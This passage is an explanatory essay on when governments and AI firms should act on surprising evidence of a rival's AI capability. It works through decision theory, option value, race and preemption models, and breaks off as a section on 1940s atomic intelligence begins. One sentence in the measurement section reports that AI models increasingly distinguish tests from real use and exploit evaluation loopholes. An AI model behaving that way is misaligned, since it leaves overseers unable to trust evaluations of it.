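# When to act and when to wait after surprising evidence about a rival's AI capability

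## The choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence

Governments and AI companies base decisions about export controls, security budgets, release dates and time for safety testing partly on how far behind they believe their rivals' AI is. A *capability surprise* is evidence that a rival's AI can do much more, or much less, than the decision-maker thought.

Suppose a government believes that a foreign laboratory trails the leading domestic companies by about a year. The laboratory then publishes a model whose test scores nearly match those of the best domestic models. Officials have already prepared tighter limits on chip sales, emergency spending, and lighter checks on domestic developers. The scores may reflect real ability, or the model may have seen the test questions during training and be much weaker at anything else. Government testers could probably find out which in a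 month. Officials can respond now, on evidence that may be misleading, or wait for the results and risk responding too late.

Officials can misjudge a rival in two ways. A *false alarm* is judging the rival to be close when it is not, and a *miss* is judging it to be behind when it is close. An *overreaction* is a response larger than the evidence justified when officials chose it, whatever they learned later. A government can therefore have a false alarm without overreacting, if it took a sensible precaution against a threat that turns out not to exist, and it can overreact by panicking over a rumour that turns out to be true.

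*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of the problem, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early on AI risks, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Decision theory offers a way to weigh these risks, though it cannot remove the dilemma. The *value of information* is how much obtaining some evidence before choosing reduces the expected loss. The *cost of delay* is the extra loss from taking a justified measure later rather than now. Waiting makes sense while the value of information exceeds the cost of delay.

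### What a surprise changes

News about a rival can change officials' estimates of how capable the rival's AI is, how fast it is improving, or how well they can measure either. Officials who confuse these changes are liable to respond to the wrong one.

Analysts usually express a rival's level as a *capability gap*, the number of months its best AI trails the leader's. CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five domains, including software engineering and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, with problems that developers could not have trained on.

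A rival's newest model can be closer to the leading models than its last one was, even if the rival hasn't sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If a new model is five months behind and its predecessor was nine months behind, the new gap is still well within the usual range and is, on its own, weak evidence that the rival has sped up.

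Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the result depends on the leader's speed as well as the rival's ability. Epoch AI also compared closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, which is roughly two points a month. If the leaders doubled their pace, the same eight-point gap would shrink to two months, and the rival would look twice as close even though the difference in capability hadn't changed.

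Measurements of a rival's capability can also be unreliable. *How far behind are open models?* pooled results from 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose data is not public, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. An official who saw only the public scores would think the rival about twice as close as one who saw the private scores. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Quick tests also cover little. CAISI labelled its results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 preliminary, from "a small set of public and private benchmarks". If a surprise shows that one's own tests had been missing something, the estimates for every other rival are also in doubt.

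### An invented example in numbers

In this example, a decision-maker thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the rival is close and a 0.7 probability that it is behind. The losses below are in arbitrary units, which can be read as billions of dollars.

| | Rival is close (0.3) | Rival is behind (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 20 |
| Never act | 60 | 0 |

Acting costs less when the rival is close because the measure then does some good, which offsets part of its price. When the rival is behind, the whole 20 is waste. The expected losses are:

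- Act now: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17
- Never act: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0 = 18

Acting is therefore slightly better. To find the probability *p* at which the better choice changes, set the two losses equal: 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 60*p*, which gives *p* = 20/70, or 2/7 (about 0.29). The decision-maker should act if the probability is above that and wait if it is below.

Now suppose an infallible source could immediately reveal whether the rival is close. The decision-maker would act only if it were, and would lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 17 − 3 = 14, and no real investigation in this example can be worth more than that.

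Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one raises an alarm 90% of the time when the rival is close and 20% of the time when the rival is behind. The decision-maker acts only if the test raises an alarm.

| The truth and the test result | Probability | Loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, alarm | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Close, no alarm (miss) | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 60 | 1.8 |
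| Behind, alarm (false alarm) | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Behind, no alarm | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7.3, so the test is worth 17 − 7.3 = 9.7.

The test is worth that much because its result can change the choice. An alarm raises the probability that the rival is close from 0.3 to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and silence lowers it to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. The switching point is 2/7, so the decision-maker would respond after an alarm and wait after silence. If the decision-maker had started out 90% sure that the rival was close, the probability would have stayed above 2/7 even after silence. They would have responded either way, and the test would have been worth nothing. With these losses, the test has some value for any starting probability between about 0.08 and 0.76, and its value is highest, at exactly 10, when the starting probability is 2/7.

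This matters because nobody really knows that the probability is 0.3. At 0.2, never acting has a lower expected loss than acting (12 against 18). At 0.4, acting has the lower expected loss (16 against 24). Two advisers who hold these estimates will disagree about whether to respond, but both should want the test first, because it lowers the expected loss by 5.8 at 0.2 and 7.6 at 0.4.

The calculation so far assumes that the test takes no time. Suppose instead that, if the rival is close, the loss from acting late grows by 5 with each week of waiting. This extra loss arises only if the rival is close and the test detects it, which has a probability of 0.27, so each week adds 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 to the expected loss. The loss from a miss is 60 however long the test takes. Waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now as long as 7.3 plus 1.35 per week stays below 17. Dividing the difference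 of 9.7 by 1.35 gives 7.2, so the decision-maker can wait about 7 weeks.

Each of the three kinds of surprise changes a different part of this calculation. News about the rival's level changes the 0.3. News about its speed changes the weekly cost. If that doubles to 10, the time worth waiting halves to 3.6 weeks. Doubt about measurement changes the reliability of the test. If the test catches only 60% of close rivals, its value drops to 5.2 and the longest wait it can justify drops to a little under 6 weeks. A weaker test therefore justifies a shorter wait, even though poor evidence may seem like a reason to ask for more time.

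An interim measure can make a longer wait worthwhile. Suppose a reversible measure, such as tighter security or a temporary hold on certain sales, halves the weekly loss from waiting but adds a fixed loss of 1. The test is then worth 9.7 − 1 = 8.7, and the loss from each week of delay is 0.675. Dividing 8.7 by 0.675 gives 12.9, so waiting is worthwhile if the test takes less than about 13 weeks. The measure itself is worth taking only if the test takes longer than about a week and a half.

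*Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)*, a model of how firms adopt AI, draws a related contrast between waiting and running a small trial. A firm that waits keeps its options open but builds no capability, while a firm that pays for a pilot learns something it can use when deciding whether to commit. According to the paper, a pilot has value only if it improves the firm's position at that later decision. Likewise, a government that imposes a holding measure and then fails to run the test bears the burden of the measure without gaining anything from it.

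### Irreversible choices and the option to wait

The example assumes that the cost of acting cannot be recovered. A measure is *irreversible* when the decision-maker cannot recover its costs or undo its effects if the evidence proves wrong. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and the idea grew out of work on irreversible decisions.

Economists first studied the value of waiting through decisions about land. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) and explains it with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. The income from farming is certain, but the value of the forest is not. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it for two periods yields 320, while clearing it after the first yields 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it for both periods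 yields 60, and clearing it after the first still yields 140. An owner who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, compared with 320 or 60 for one who commits to keeping the forest. Clearing the forest today rules out waiting, and a standard comparison of average costs and benefits ignores that loss, so it is biased towards clearing.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. The paper's example is a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

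Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their simplest case is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with even odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600, which is $200 from this year's sale plus $2,000 for the expected $200 a year after that, minus the $1,600 cost. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an even chance of a profit worth about $1,545 today, or $773 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth $173, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale.

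In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) stated that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The seven-week limit in the invented example comes from putting numbers into this rule.

Economists use "option value" for more than one quantity. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes the quasi-option value of the environmental literature from the option value of Dixit and Pindyck. The first compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing, and the second compares waiting and learning with committing now. These comparisons can favor different choices. Suppose the test in the invented example takes seven and a half weeks, so that waiting for it gives an expected loss of about 17.4. The quasi-option value is positive, because holding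 off without a test loses 18, but acting today is still better, with a loss of 17. A report that "the option value is positive" therefore does not by itself show that anyone should wait, because the term may refer to the quasi-option value.

According to the OECD chapter, there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot resolve the ignorance. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) argues that delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action itself to become more useful. The benefits of acting often shrink week by week, and sometimes the opportunity disappears. The same post treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Some effects fade when the effort behind them stops, and others persist unless someone works to undo them. A public accusation against a rival is much harder to reverse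 than a hold on a shipment, which is among the easier actions to undo.

### When the harm is irreversible too

Waiting is the cautious course only if it does no lasting damage. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observes that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". Money spent on cutting pollution cannot be recovered if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution proves harmful, all or some of it will remain in the air, so there is also a reason to act now.

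Pindyck's worked example shows that acting now and waiting can be close in value. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with even odds, and the policy would be worth adopting then only at $30. The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today because its benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years leaves only a 50% chance of having to spend the $2 billion and delays any spending, which together save $1.330 billion in present value. Waiting also allows more pollution, at an expected cost of $1.243 billion, so it is better than acting now by $87 million.

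Pindyck then changes only the pollutant's decay rate, from 2% a year to 1%, so that the damage lasts longer. The cost of waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now becomes the better choice.

If the future harm will instead be either nothing or $40 a ton, the average is unchanged but the uncertainty is greater, and waiting now wins by $506 million. This is because delay helps only in the good outcome, where the government is glad it did not spend the money. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after a similar result of Bernanke's. The invented example has the same structure. Compared with acting at once, a free test saves 20 in the 56% of cases where the rival is behind and the test gives no alarm, which adds 11.2. It loses 50 in the 3% of cases where it misses a close rival, which takes away 1.5. The difference is the same 9.7 as before, and all of the gain comes from cases where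 the rival is behind.

In environmental models, the irreversibility of a policy often matters more than the irreversibility of the damage, according to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee. Sims later re-examined that result for cases where a tipping point triggers irreversible damage. It would be rash to apply the finding to AI, because a rival that gains a lasting military or commercial lead looks more like a tipping point than like a slow build-up of acid in a lake. Publishing a model's parameters is also irreversible, since nobody can collect all the copies. And a rival, unlike pollution, may move faster because it expects to be stopped. This creates pressure for *preemption*, which means acting early because the other side may otherwise act first.

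Economists have also disagreed about whether the prospect of better knowledge is a reason to wait when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to act. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a society that consumes something that may be toxic, where the harm depends on the total consumed over time. If scientists will soon know more, society has a reason to postpone sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary ("learn then act"). But postponing them leaves society more exposed if the news is bad, which is a reason to cut back early ("act then learn"). They find that the prospect of better knowledge justifies earlier prevention only if *prudence*, the tendency to put more aside when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. They call the conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

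Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the original result is more robust than this literature suggests. They find that when a choice made today narrows tomorrow's choices, the prospect of learning generally does favour the more flexible course, and the real exceptions are special cases. The dispute matters in practice for a government facing a capability surprise, because it can adopt most of its measures in part. It can restrict some chips or all of them, and a small early step may be right even when it is better to wait on the full package.

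### Holding back rules for AI

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same theory to AI legislation, where the decision-maker is a legislature and the uncertainty concerns a whole technology. It argues that lawmakers hold a "regulatory real option". They can pass a law now or wait, and passing one too early gives up some of the value of that flexibility. On this view, law lagging behind technology is not an emergency. In the meantime, American agencies can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal AI-related regulations, standards and other documents.

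*Regulatory real options*, by the US research centre CGO, sets out the argument more fully. Dixit and Pindyck argued that waiting to invest is valuable when the investor cannot fully recover the cost, the returns are uncertain, and the investor has some freedom over timing. The centre finds all three conditions in regulation. Its evidence for the first includes an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated, and the Patriot Act of 2001, some of whose surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a rule may go unamended because it works. The Patriot Act is a better example, though a mixed one, because Congress made most of the temporary provisions permanent in 2006 but the few that stayed temporary lapsed in 2020.

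CGO concedes that the value of a regulation today may still exceed the value of delaying it. It also quotes draft guidance from the US budget office that postponement may be especially costly where a rule protects against irreversible harm. That is Pindyck's second irreversibility, and Rinehart's essay covers it only briefly, with the claim that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. This is reasonable for a danger that leaves time to respond once it is detected, but detection is of very little use when there is no such time.

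The case for waiting also depends on how a government learns. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds this for proposals to delay AI adoption until its harms are understood. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, the model generally favours faster adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also lets society learn about risks over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. After a capability surprise, the value of waiting depends on what access testers have to the rival's model. They can learn a lot in a month about a model they can download, but they may learn almost nothing about one that the rival keeps inside its own buildings, in which case waiting only delays action.

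Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same options theory as Rinehart but conclude that regulation should err towards caution because the possible harm is so large. They treat regulation as an investment that a government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. They disagree with Rinehart and CGO mostly about facts. Rinehart and CGO assume that rules are hard to undo and that harms will leave time for a response. Gibson and Tang assume that governments will reopen rules when new evidence arrives and that some harms may be close to existential.

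The strongest reply to the argument for waiting is that an option to act later is worth having only if the government can use it. Winter and Bullock (2026) share Rinehart's dislike of premature rules, but argue in *Radical Optionality* that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. A government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

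In the invented example, suppose the response needs four weeks of preparation and the test also takes four weeks. If preparation starts only after the alarm, the response comes eight weeks late, and the expected loss is 7.3 + 8 × 1.35 = 18.1. That is slightly worse than never acting, so the test is useless, even though its accuracy has not changed. If preparation runs alongside the test, the response comes four weeks late and the expected loss is 12.7. Starting preparation early is therefore worth up to 5.3, even though in most cases the decision-maker will never use what it prepared.

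Bullock (2026) acknowledges the libertarian objection that a government with a new tool may start to see more situations as calling for it. In the example, officials who have a response ready might act on weaker alarms. Each additional percentage point of false alarms adds 0.7 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.14 to the expected loss, so the false-alarm rate would have to rise from 20% to about 58% before it cancelled the benefit of being ready.

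## How a rival's own moves change the value of waiting

The invented example assumes that delay does harm at a steady rate, but a real rival keeps working while officials wait. The planned response may achieve nothing once the rival has finished training its next model, bought the chips it needs before export limits begin, or published its model's parameters.

Let *q* be the probability that a rival that is in fact close moves out of reach before the test result arrives. The loss is then 60, whatever the decision-maker does. Leave the weekly cost of delay aside. A close rival that the test misses already costs 60, so *q* matters only when the rival is close and the test raises an alarm, which has a probability of 0.27. The expected losses are:

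- Act now: 17
- Wait for the test: 7.3 + 0.27 × (60 − 10) × *q* = 7.3 + 13.5*q*

Waiting is better while 13.5*q* is less than 9.7, or *q* is below about 0.72. For a decision-maker who starts at 0.3, waiting can therefore still be better even if the rival will probably get away.

If the initial probability that the rival is close is instead 0.7, acting now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Waiting for the test has an expected loss of 0.63 × 10 + 0.07 × 60 + 0.06 × 20 = 11.7, so the test is worth only 1.3. The chance that the rival is close and the test detects this also rises to 0.63, so the possible escape adds 0.63 × 50 × *q* = 31.5*q* to the expected loss from waiting. Waiting is therefore better only while *q* is below 1.3/31.5, or about 0.04.

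| Initial probability that the rival is close | Value of the test | Highest *q* at which waiting pays | Longest wait if a close rival has a 10% chance of escaping each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 0.72 | 12 weeks |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.24 | 2.7 weeks |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 3 days |

The limit falls so steeply because an alarm would mostly confirm what a worried decision-maker already believes, while losing through an escape becomes more likely. Alarming news therefore leaves less time to check it. A holding measure also helps less when the starting probability is higher. If it reduced *q* to zero at a loss of 1, the test would be worth 8.7 at a starting probability of 0.3, but only 0.3 at 0.7.

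The rival's expectations also affect *q*, so some tests are worth running only if the rival doesn't know about them. If it learns that officials are testing its model and will restrict its chip supply after an alarm, it has a reason to hurry. If that raises *q* to 0.75, waiting would lose 17.4 even from a starting probability of 0.3, and acting at once would be better.

### Preemption

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies the same pressure in investment. Two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt gains partly at the other's expense.

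Suppose, for example, that the leader earns 2 if it adopts in year one, 5 in year two, 8 in year three and 10 in year four, while the follower always earns 5. A firm with no rival would wait until year four. But a firm that expects its rival to move in year four can earn 8 by moving in year three, which beats the 5 it would get by following. The rival can work this out and move in year two. Because each firm tries to move before the other, the leader ends up earning only 5, the same as the follower, and neither would gain by moving earlier still.

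Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the advantage of leading is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together later. Weeds (2002) added uncertainty about the technology and found that the option to wait can be valuable enough that both rivals delay. Preemption therefore requires both a rival and a large enough advantage from going first.

### Racing when everyone shares the danger

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger would not slow a race down. Tan treats the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work, as an option to deploy. Deployment succeeds with some probability and otherwise causes a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally.

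Say that success has a probability of 0.8, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 200, and the prize is worth 30, all of it to the leader. These figures are invented, but the formulas are Tan's:

- Lead: 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −26
- Follow: −0.2 × 200 = −40

Each side prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 10/0.8 = 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each side expects to lose by leading but to lose more by following. The catastrophe lowers both expected payoffs by 40, so it doesn't affect which option a side prefers. If the catastrophe costs 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse danger only widens the region.

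Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, would not stop the race by themselves. A disaster might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the added harm cancels out of the decision to race. A disaster could even speed both sides up. If one side believes that its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even for a worthless prize. Tan argues that a warning helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a deposit that they forfeit for deploying uncertified systems, or by giving the loser a share of the prize.

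The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that at least one side will deploy. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither side deploys, where both would get zero in the example and avoid a loss of 26 or 40. Tan argues that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true in the last days before a deployment, but it rules out the possibility that one side's restraint would change what the other does.

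*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) restores that possibility. In the model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and each immediately sees when the other stops. Development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Neither firm goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. Greater risk makes this point come earlier, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

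Public remarks by AI executives fit this model better than Tan's. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. These remarks don't commit either company to anything, and the model also makes a convenient assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

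### When each side would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1. The harm from losing control, *C*, falls on both states and can be larger than 1.

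The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which small leads matter a great deal. "Well ahead" means the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| Situation | Leader pauses if *C* is above | Laggard pauses if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level, other side pauses | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Level, other side races | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Leader well ahead, other side pauses | 0 | 3.6 |
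| Leader well ahead, other side races | 1.4 | 16.4 |

These thresholds produce four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. This happens when *C* is below 1.6 if the states are level, or below 1.4 if the leader is well ahead. In Trust, which covers 1.6 to 8.9 for level states, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Subversion occurs only when one state leads. If the leader is well ahead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. Above these ranges, both states pause, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

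A capability surprise can change the conditions under which a state will pause, even if no one's view of the danger changes. When *C* = 5, a leader that believes it is well ahead will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will then pause too. If the leader learns that they are level, it will pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same, and it has just found out how little it knew about that rival.

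The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the model's technological uncertainty lowers it to 2.2, because a lead or a sprint then has less effect on who wins. The model also assumes that both sides know the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that doubt about the gap would leave more room for a pause, but they do not model this.

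In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard gambles on a risky technology while still behind only if it is fairly capable and the rivals are strongly hostile. Otherwise it holds back until it catches up. A rival that has just closed most of the gap is therefore more worrying than one far behind.

### Preventive war when progress is hidden

A state can also try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. *Preventive action* aims to keep a rival from gaining a capability, and its most extreme form is war. Political scientists have mostly modelled it for nuclear weapons.

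In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) treat arming as a choice. If a stronger state could see every weapons programme, and would rather attack than let one succeed, its rival would have no reason to start one, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when a state can hide its programme, because the weaker state may gamble on secrecy and the stronger state may attack on ambiguous evidence.

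Suppose the stronger state would lose 10 units by attacking and 30 if its rival completed a programme. Attacking is worthwhile if the probability that a programme exists is above one third. At 40%, the state would lose an average of 12 by holding back and 10 by attacking, so it attacks, despite a 60% chance that the rival has no programme. On these figures, a war that followed from a false alarm would not be an overreaction.

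In Bas and Coe's (2016) *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme over time. It gets imperfect evidence of the programme's progress and finds war attractive only when it believes the rival is close to success. Until then, waiting carries little risk, and the problem may go away.

With the same costs, suppose that each year the programme has a 0.2 chance of collapsing or ending in a deal, and a chance *h* of succeeding. Waiting a year, and attacking then if the programme is still running, costs 30*h* + 10 × (0.8 − *h*) = 8 + 20*h*. This is less than 10, the cost of attacking now, if *h* is below 0.1. The most important estimate is therefore *h*, which is also the one intelligence services find hardest to make. A report that raises *h* from 0.05 to 0.15 changes the better choice from waiting to attacking now, even though success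 within the year remains unlikely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would readily fight over AI. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. In the models above, an attack is never worthwhile if it would harm the attacker more than the rival's completed programme would. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

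They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this makes mistaken attacks more likely. Sabotage, which some strategists propose as a deterrent, would do the same, because it is less risky for the attacker and so looks worthwhile even when the threat is less probable.

### Whether better information makes a race safer

Free information can never increase a single decision-maker's expected loss, because they can ignore it. This doesn't hold in a race, because what each side knows changes what the other does.

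Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, found that information can increase the danger of a race to build the first powerful AI, as can more teams and more enmity between them. In their model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for ability minus safety precautions wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

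A two-team case shows why. Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If both abilities are public, the weaker team can overtake the leader whenever the leader's safety level exceeds the gap between their abilities, so the leader sets its safety level equal to that gap. The average gap is one third, so the chance of disaster is two in three. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one in two.

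Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model states racing to field a dangerous military technology. The races vary in decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals has opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners.

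In the two-team case, public knowledge makes the race safer than ignorance when the gap between the teams is larger than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and more dangerous when the gap is smaller. In this model, a government that publishes evidence that a rival has drawn level would therefore make the race more dangerous. The average result is bad partly because even the slightest lead decides the race.

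In these models, neither side can respond to what it learns. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be sustained, and the firms hold back because a firm caught going faster would face a race.

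Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and each firm can hide its internal progress for six months. A firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate risk, firms keep holding back only if the hidden period is short enough, so outside evaluators can help by reporting on internal AI models. But the firms in this model see each other's released capabilities exactly. Real benchmarks are imprecise, and a false alarm could set off the race the threat was meant to prevent.

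Faster news does not always help either, and a modest improvement in monitoring can make matters worse when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. In their numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, one possible outcome is that willing firms stop immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is an endless race, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

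The disagreement over information is therefore mostly about timing. Learning that they are close encourages both rivals to cut corners if they have only one choice left, but it can support restraint if they can still watch and respond to each other. A surprise a year before a decisive deployment calls for a different disclosure policy than one a week before.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

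All these race models depend on a substantial prize for the winner, and several assume an overwhelming one. Tan sets the follower's share close to zero, arguing that the first general AI would let its owner dominate every field.

Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute over whether leading in AI would give a decisive advantage. Those who expect it to think that AI could speed up its own development, and that the leader might then find a rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that rivals could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other doubters expect espionage to erase any lead. Inventions also have to pass through procurement and production before they change the balance of power.

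Present-day gaps support the doubters' view, but only for present-day AI. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, which suggests that followers can reproduce most advances fairly soon. But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, seven months would contain almost six years of ordinary progress. That could matter a great deal in a war if factories could keep up, though nobody has good evidence on whether they could.

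Sharing the prize weakens the race in Tan's model, but only a large share for the follower ends it. With the figures used earlier, a follower's share of 30% is enough to remove the incentive to deploy first for a prize of 30. Closing the suicide region for prizes of every size takes a share of about 44%. Doubters therefore need to show more than that the loser would keep something. The two sides' beliefs also matter more than the truth. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

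The invented example contains the same assumption, because a rival that moves out of reach causes a loss of 60 whatever anyone does. Suppose instead that a late response still helps and limits the loss to 35. A decision-maker who starts at 0.3 should then wait for the test even if a close rival is certain to move out of reach, because the expected loss from waiting is 7.3 + 0.27 × 25 = 14.05, against 17 for acting now. The change helps one who starts at 0.7 much less, since the highest tolerable *q* only doubles, from about 0.04 to 0.08.

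## Two atomic surprises: Germany in 1944 and the Soviet Union in 1949

In the 1940s, American officials twice misjudged how close a rival was to an atomic bomb. They feared that Germany was close to having one when it was nowhere near, and later thought the Soviet Union was still years away shortly before its first test. The US government has since declassified many of the estimates and memoranda from this period, so readers can compare what officials knew when they made their choices with what came out later.

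### Germany: a false alarm

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. Germany had several of the world's leading physicists and soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a fission bomb was feasible. The United States and Britain set out to build one, chiefly because they feared Hitler would get one first, and later combined their work in the Manhattan Project.

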